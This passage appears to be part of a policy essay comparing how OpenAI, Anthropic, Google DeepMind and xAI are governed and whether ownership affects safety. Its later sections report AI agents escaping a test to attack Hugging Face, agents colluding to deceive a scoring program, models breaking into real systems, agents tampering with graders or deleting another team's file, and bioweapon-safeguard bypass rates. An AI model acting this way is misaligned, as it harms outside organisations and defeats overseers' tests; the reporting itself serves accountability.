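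The attorneys general attached conditions to the deal, 20 by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), another group of critics. The condition the group considers most important requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues (California Attorney General, 2025). This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who weigh the public purpose against shareholders' returns.

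The stricter rule applies to safety decisions, but Bracy complains that the company's charter does not define the term. According to Not For Private Gain, however, the attorneys general counted everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides as a safety decision. The committee can therefore make the stricter rule apply to a question by taking it up.

The same committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds, but it does not have to approve each release. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee's power matters only if its members learn of a problem in time and are willing to overrule him.

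The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also act. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the restructuring in court, but Bracy reported in July 2026 that the office was still investigating OpenAI.

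### One set of directors on two boards

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final deal protects the mission better than the earlier plan. But she says of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Delaware's attorney general gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the chair of its safety committee, who do not sit on the company's board. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, already met this condition. The Foundation says Paul Christiano joined its board on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He attends meetings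 of OpenAI's company board as a non-voting observer.

Kolter and Christiano can warn the other directors, and Kolter's committee can stop a release. But the two of them cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, and only that board can replace the company's directors.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control of OpenAI is illusory, because it has never imposed its values on the business. It came closest in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, but the dismissal was reversed within days. The conditions placed on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring give the Foundation clearer legal powers than the old board had, but employees can still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

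### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against other interests, but they have wide discretion in how they do it. Under the Delaware Code, a director meets this duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict. The law therefore allows directors to delay a profitable model for safety's sake, but it usually also protects directors who release one after weighing the risks.

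Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. At an unlisted company, they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion soon after it listed in November 2026, so 2 per cent would have cost about $30 billion. A campaign group can now reach the $2 million threshold by buying about 22,500 shares. It would still have to persuade a court that the directors' decision was indefensible.

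People who own no shares cannot bring this kind of case, even if a model puts them in great danger. They can sue for damages after an accident, as the victims of any company can.

### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to choose one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three. It now has the right to choose four of seven.

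The trust has seats for five trustees. Four were serving when the company listed: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The trustees choose new trustees themselves and, like the boards of many non-profit hospitals, are accountable to almost no one.

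Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a trust with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the current trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. They may be good at spotting conflicts of interest, but they would need advice from others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

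The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the prospectus gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they chose, and those directors or their replacements would then have to overrule management. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board. Management therefore seems to decide unless the board steps in.

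The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and a director chosen by investors. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

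### The founders' votes

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's listing raised about $117 billion after costs, including money from private share sales to suppliers and other technology companies. The company also divided votes and profits among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
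| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their special share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the whole board will take longer (KSL's *Who controls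 powerful AI?*).

The founders' votes should protect managers from shareholders who want quick profits. Pressure from such shareholders seems to have made listed coal mines more dangerous, so this protection may help safety. But the votes protect managers equally well from shareholders who want the company to be more careful.

### Who can change the trust

Critics have long doubted that the trust could survive a serious dispute. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. The charter in force just before the listing required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders to turn the trust's stock into ordinary shares. But loops suspected that the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October, contained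 another way to dissolve the trust.

Anthropic's listing gave employees a say through Class E shares, which serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but public investors alone cannot.

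Class E shares pay nothing, but many of the employees who hold them also own ordinary Anthropic shares. If the trust's directors tried to slow the company down and the share price fell, these employees, who have the deciding votes, would lose money. That gives them a reason to side with management, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. But some employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might side with the trust.

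According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose if the trust lost all its stock. But only those with a financial interest would then choose the directors.

### Investors without votes

Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither can vote on ordinary matters. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, yet its offer of jobs did much to defeat the board. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers of chips and computing power govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay. According to Zinner, there is no sign that any supplier has used these contracts to pressure Anthropic.

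Anthropic's own spending commitments may matter more than any supplier's threats. It has agreed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, while its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Even trustees who own no shares would have to ask how the company could pay its bills if it stopped releasing models.

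Anthropic could afford a pause for the moment. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and the $117 billion from the sale brought the total to about three and a half times that year's commitments. The listing therefore made a pause more affordable, even though it added shareholders who would dislike one. That reserve will shrink if Anthropic orders more computing power on the assumption that sales will keep rising.

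### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has no separate body to protect its mission. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company, so its directors may put outsiders first only if this also serves shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They could use those votes to make the company more cautious, but nobody could force them to.

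Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, which shows that the status gives little protection when the controlling owner no longer wants it. SpaceX, the rocket company that Musk controls, bought xAI in February 2026.

| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who can remove them | Who can sue over the mission | Who gains if the company grows |
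|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the company's board or the Foundation's safety committee | The company's board can remove the chief executive; the Foundation can remove that board and choose the committee | The two attorneys general; shareholders with large enough holdings | The Foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors |
| Anthropic | Management, or the board if it steps in | The board can remove managers; the trust can remove four directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Founders, employees, Amazon, Google and public shareholders, but not the trustees |
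| Google DeepMind | Its own managers, or Alphabet's managers and board | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | Nobody, since the mission is not a legal duty | Alphabet's shareholders, including Page and Brin |
| xAI | Musk and the managers he appoints | In practice, only Musk | Nobody, since it is no longer a public benefit corporation | Musk and SpaceX's other shareholders |

At OpenAI, a charity's committee can block a product directly, and public officials can go to court if the charity neglects its purpose. Anthropic's trustees have less power over releases, but they are more independent of the company's profits than most of the OpenAI charity's directors, who also serve on the board of the business.

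### Controllers who own shares

The founders' special share at Anthropic carries no claim on profits, but they also hold ordinary shares that do. According to Lichtenberg, each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, or about 1.4 per cent of the company. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion. When growth raises the share price, the founders become richer immediately, even if they sell no shares and receive no dividends.

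Suppose that delaying a model for extra tests would reduce Anthropic's value by 2 per cent, or $30 billion, and would spare outsiders $50 billion of expected harm. The delay would cost each founder about $427 million and a trustee nothing. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so about $85 million of the loss would come out of their personal fortune and the rest out of their charitable giving.

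| Who decides | Share of the company | Personal loss from the delay | Concern for outsiders needed to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole owner | 100% | $30 billion | 60 cents per dollar of harm |
| An owner of two-fifths | 40% | $12 billion | 24 cents |
| An Anthropic founder | 1.4% | $427 million | 0.9 cents |
| A trustee | None | Nothing | Any concern at all |

The last column shows how much of their own money the decision-maker must be willing to give up to spare outsiders a dollar of harm. A founder willing to give up even one cent would accept the delay, while a sole owner would need to be unusually generous. Separating control from ownership can therefore greatly reduce the effect of the profit motive, even if the controllers still own some shares.

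This calculation works only if everyone agrees on the size of the danger. Nobody knows how large it is, and a person with $21 billion in company stock has a reason to believe the lower estimates. The founders may also think Anthropic has to stay ahead of less careful rivals to do any good, in which case growth serves the mission as well as their own wealth. The trustees don't have this financial bias, but they depend on the company for much of their information.

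A non-profit controller can also have a financial conflict of interest. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a delay that reduced its value by 2 per cent would cost the Foundation about $5.2 billion that it could have spent on medical research and its other causes. The Foundation's directors could not keep that money for themselves, but they might care a great deal about what it would fund. The attorneys general's conditions forbid OpenAI's directors to consider the financial interests of shareholders, including the Foundation, when they decide on safety, but it is hard to prove what a director considered. The Foundation could reduce the conflict by keeping its Class N stock and selling its other shares for cash, since its funds would then no longer depend on OpenAI's growth.

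## Have AI companies behaved differently under different owners?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI differ in who may put safety before profit, but that matters only if it changes what the companies do. Even a company that sought only profit would spend something on safety, because its customers want AI that works. Only what a company does for safety beyond that should be credited to its ownership.

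### Safety that customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety customers would pay for. It assumes that one developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travellers' questions. The language model cuts an agency's costs but sometimes makes a harmful mistake, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation then suffers, or it pays a fine. Safety training makes these mistakes rarer, though each extra round helps less than the one before.

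The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds safety training if it wants to, and competes with the others for travellers. The developer pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still has a reason to prevent accidents because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Competition makes the agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each hopes to take business from the others by having fewer accidents. If there are five agencies with fairly similar services, and doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents, then by Tsoy's formulas each agency gives its version of the model about 53 per cent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

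Adding competing agencies can instead reduce safety training, because each agency then sells less and loses less from accidents. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to ten in a market of fixed size reduces the safety training behind each agency's version by a third. This holds as long as the agencies do some of the training themselves. If there are enough agencies, the developer may do all of it, because its work makes every agency's version safer.

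The developer may also do too little safety training, because it has to share the benefit of a safer model with the agencies. If the agencies keep half of the benefit, and the developer needs four times as much data to be twice as useful to them, it does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference themselves, at a higher cost.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and harm to outsiders affects its result only if that harm costs an agency money. The model therefore fits Trout's point that customers reward companies for accurate chatbots but not for working to prevent a rare catastrophe.

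### Which dangers companies study

Commercial incentives may also affect which risks companies investigate. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Safety and reliability accounted for 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. But only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people are using AI, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 per cent at the universities. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but they produced 53 on misinformation, compared with about eight from the companies.

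Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid these subjects partly because the findings could be used against them in court. A company's records of how people use its products could reveal bias or manipulation, and outside researchers rarely see them. Another reason given in the paper, which has little to do with profit, is that many researchers at these companies worry most about future catastrophes. A company that studies how to control very powerful models may be neglecting its current customers while doing what outsiders most need.

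The gap between 4 and 6 per cent is also small, and it depends on a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The study combines companies with very different owners, so it describes commercial research in general but cannot show whether a trust or a non-profit changes that research.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test.

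Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but it still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

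OpenAI and Anthropic have separate bodies to protect their missions, while Google's parent and Meta are ordinary companies under their founders' control. None of these arrangements prevented the break-ins. We can't tell whether any of them made break-ins rarer, because nobody outside the companies knows how many such tests each one ran.

As with sewage spills, the number of known incidents also depends on who looks and who reports. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. OpenAI disclosed several other incidents only after that, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company's restructuring. A company with no known incidents may be safer, or it may have watched its models less closely.

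Outside testers have found problems at both companies with special structures, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a British safety evaluation, agents running on their models took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from both companies about their safety incidents.

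### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs the same tests on models from many developers. One test measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The table, drawn from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal, gives the share of test runs in which each model cheated.

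| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google's best and worst models are 54.8 percentage points apart, while its best model and OpenAI's best are 7.2 points apart. Anthropic's models also differ from one another by more than its best model differs from OpenAI's best. Since all of a company's models have the same owner, something other than ownership, such as how the company trained each model, must explain most of this variation.

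Still, OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, which is some evidence that they take this problem more seriously. They also have a commercial reason to, because customers do not want an agent to cheat on real work. The smaller differences between models are uncertain too, since the true cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

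The companies' ranking depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page or document. In a test more relevant to harm to outsiders, single attempts to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 per cent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent of the time.

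Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, chairs the safety committee at OpenAI, whose models did best in Gray Swan's tests for cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Other testers would have to repeat its work to remove doubts about bias. Automated counts of cheating can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as minimums because the AI system used to spot cheating may miss some cases.

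### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad comparison of AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins that became public that summer.

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, they scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 respectively, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France all failed. No company got more than a C− for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a similar catastrophe.

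Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies with a separate body to protect a mission, and they ranked first and second in the index. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 36. But the grades include marks for governance and transparency, so a company can earn a better grade partly by having such a body. Using that grade as evidence that the body makes the company safer would be circular.

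Some companies' ranks also changed for reasons other than their legal structure. Meta rose from sixth to fourth without any change in who controls it. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but it had stopped being a public benefit corporation well before the previous index.

The experts found weaknesses at each of the top three companies, and these weaknesses limit what an owner's good intentions can achieve. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the internal safety review group. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could halt a release. They criticised Anthropic for describing its danger thresholds in words, without measurable limits.

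### Promises about computing power and pauses

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then dissolved the team.

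Under its old non-profit structure, OpenAI promised safety research 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time, then broke the promise, so the 2025 restructuring cannot be to blame. Computing power used for safety research cannot be used for products, and no outsider had a legal right to enforce the promise.

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause if its safeguards failed to keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

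Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a careless rival's has a 1 in 200 chance. Cancelling the careful model removes the first risk, but adds one five times as large if it leads the rival to release an extra model. Cancelling therefore makes the world safer only if the chance of the rival releasing an extra model as a result is less than 1 in 5. Nobody can measure that chance well, and a company that loses money by cancelling has a reason to overestimate it.

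Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause doesn't by itself show whether the company cares only about profit or sincerely wants to limit the damage done by careless rivals. Either kind of company could make that decision.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. These three companies and Anthropic all once banned military uses of their AI and now seek defence work, though Anthropic still limits use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Companies with such different structures made similar changes, so shared pressures such as competition and government demand are a more likely cause than ownership.

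### The campaign against Anthropic and the proposals for limits

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the weakened promise to pause. The centre said more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The Next Web (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all want the same remedy.

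Anthropic answers the charge about pausing with the argument about careless rivals. In the same month, when Axios asked about Anthropic employees' fears, the company said it might still slow down or hold models back.

A limit that applied to every developer would remove most of the problem with pausing alone. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

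These proposals don't constrain the companies until they agree on a limit that stops one of them from releasing a model. They may also conflict with competition law, which usually forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may discourage even cooperation that would benefit everyone, and suggests that Congress or regulators specify what is allowed. Anthropic had asked for such guidance in 2024. It would be difficult to allow safety agreements without letting a few dominant companies use them to keep out new competitors.

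### The critics' case

Lévesque compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She concludes that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, even though they say AI is too important to leave to ordinary business incentives. She attributes this mainly to the cost of building AI, which forces every developer to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

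Anthropic's early history is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared that November. But Anthropic was then a small company with few customers to lose, and it later released Claude as a commercial product. This history therefore also fits a weaker version of Lévesque's claim, in which the need for money gradually takes priority as a company grows.

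*OpenAI Report Card* examined the first year after OpenAI's restructuring. Its most serious charge about safety is that the company has dissolved four safety teams, including the one responsible for preparing for catastrophic risks, which it closed shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI closed two of the four, the superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, in 2024, before the restructuring, although one passage suggests that it closed all four afterwards. Two closures under each structure are no sign that the restructuring made closures more common. A company can also close a team and give its work to others, so the number of teams is a poor measure of effort.

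OpenAI also removed the word "safety" from its mission statement, according to the report card. The change may matter less than it seems, because conditions set by the attorneys general already require directors to put the mission first when they make decisions about safety.

Its findings about money are harder to dismiss. Citing evidence from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it reports that Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and another director own shares. This shows that executives can gain from a company's growth without owning any of it, so a ban on paying out profits may leave much of the profit motive in place. It does not prove that OpenAI paid too much or chose the wrong supplier.

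OpenAI has responded to some of the criticism. After the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with independent audits and rules on shutting models down. It has also set up a process for disclosing incidents. According to the report card, however, OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

### Too few companies to compare

Economists could study the sale of American reactors because they could compare dozens that were sold with dozens that were not. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and they differ in much more than ownership. Google can pay for AI with advertising revenue, while Anthropic depends on selling access to its models. The two also differ in their staff, customers and training methods.

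People also choose company structures that suit their aims. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then set up a trust. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, the founders' beliefs may explain both its caution and the trust. Setting up a similar trust at a company with different founders might change very little.

Following one company through a change of structure would avoid some of these problems, but OpenAI's restructuring is a poor experiment. At the same time, the company grew quickly, its models became far more capable, and it faced tougher competition. Anthropic and Google are an imperfect comparison group because they were reacting to the same events and to OpenAI itself.

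Most of the available measures cover the level of care a company takes, such as how often its model cheats or how well the company tests it. None of the ownership structures has kept the activity level down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built larger models and sold them more widely, and Anthropic has made spending commitments on the assumption that it will grow much more.

### Local owners and worldwide harm

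Local ownership could help with some of AI's effects. People who live beside a data centre have a reason to care about its noise, water use and generator fumes, so they would probably run it more considerately than a distant company would.

It would do very little about a global disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Suppose an accident at the company in the worked example harmed everyone in the world equally. The table shows how much different owners would spend on safety if they cared only about their own losses.

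| Owners | Share of the harm beyond the company's assets | Yearly spending on care ($ million) | Yearly odds of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who bear none of it | 0% | 18.3 | 1 in 250 |
| Everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.1% | 18.7 | 1 in 255 |
| Everyone in the United States | 4% | 29.6 | 1 in 440 |
| Everyone in the world | 100% | 78.2 | 1 in 5,000 |

Even if the whole American population owned the company, it would spend well under half of what is best for the world on safety. American owners would also receive most of the profits and any military advantage, which would give them more reason to accept risks that fall mainly on foreigners.

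In the worst case, a catastrophe would kill everyone, including the owners and their families. But their own danger is only a tiny part of the total harm, as it was for du Pont beside his gunpowder works. That danger makes them careful only if they believe it is real.
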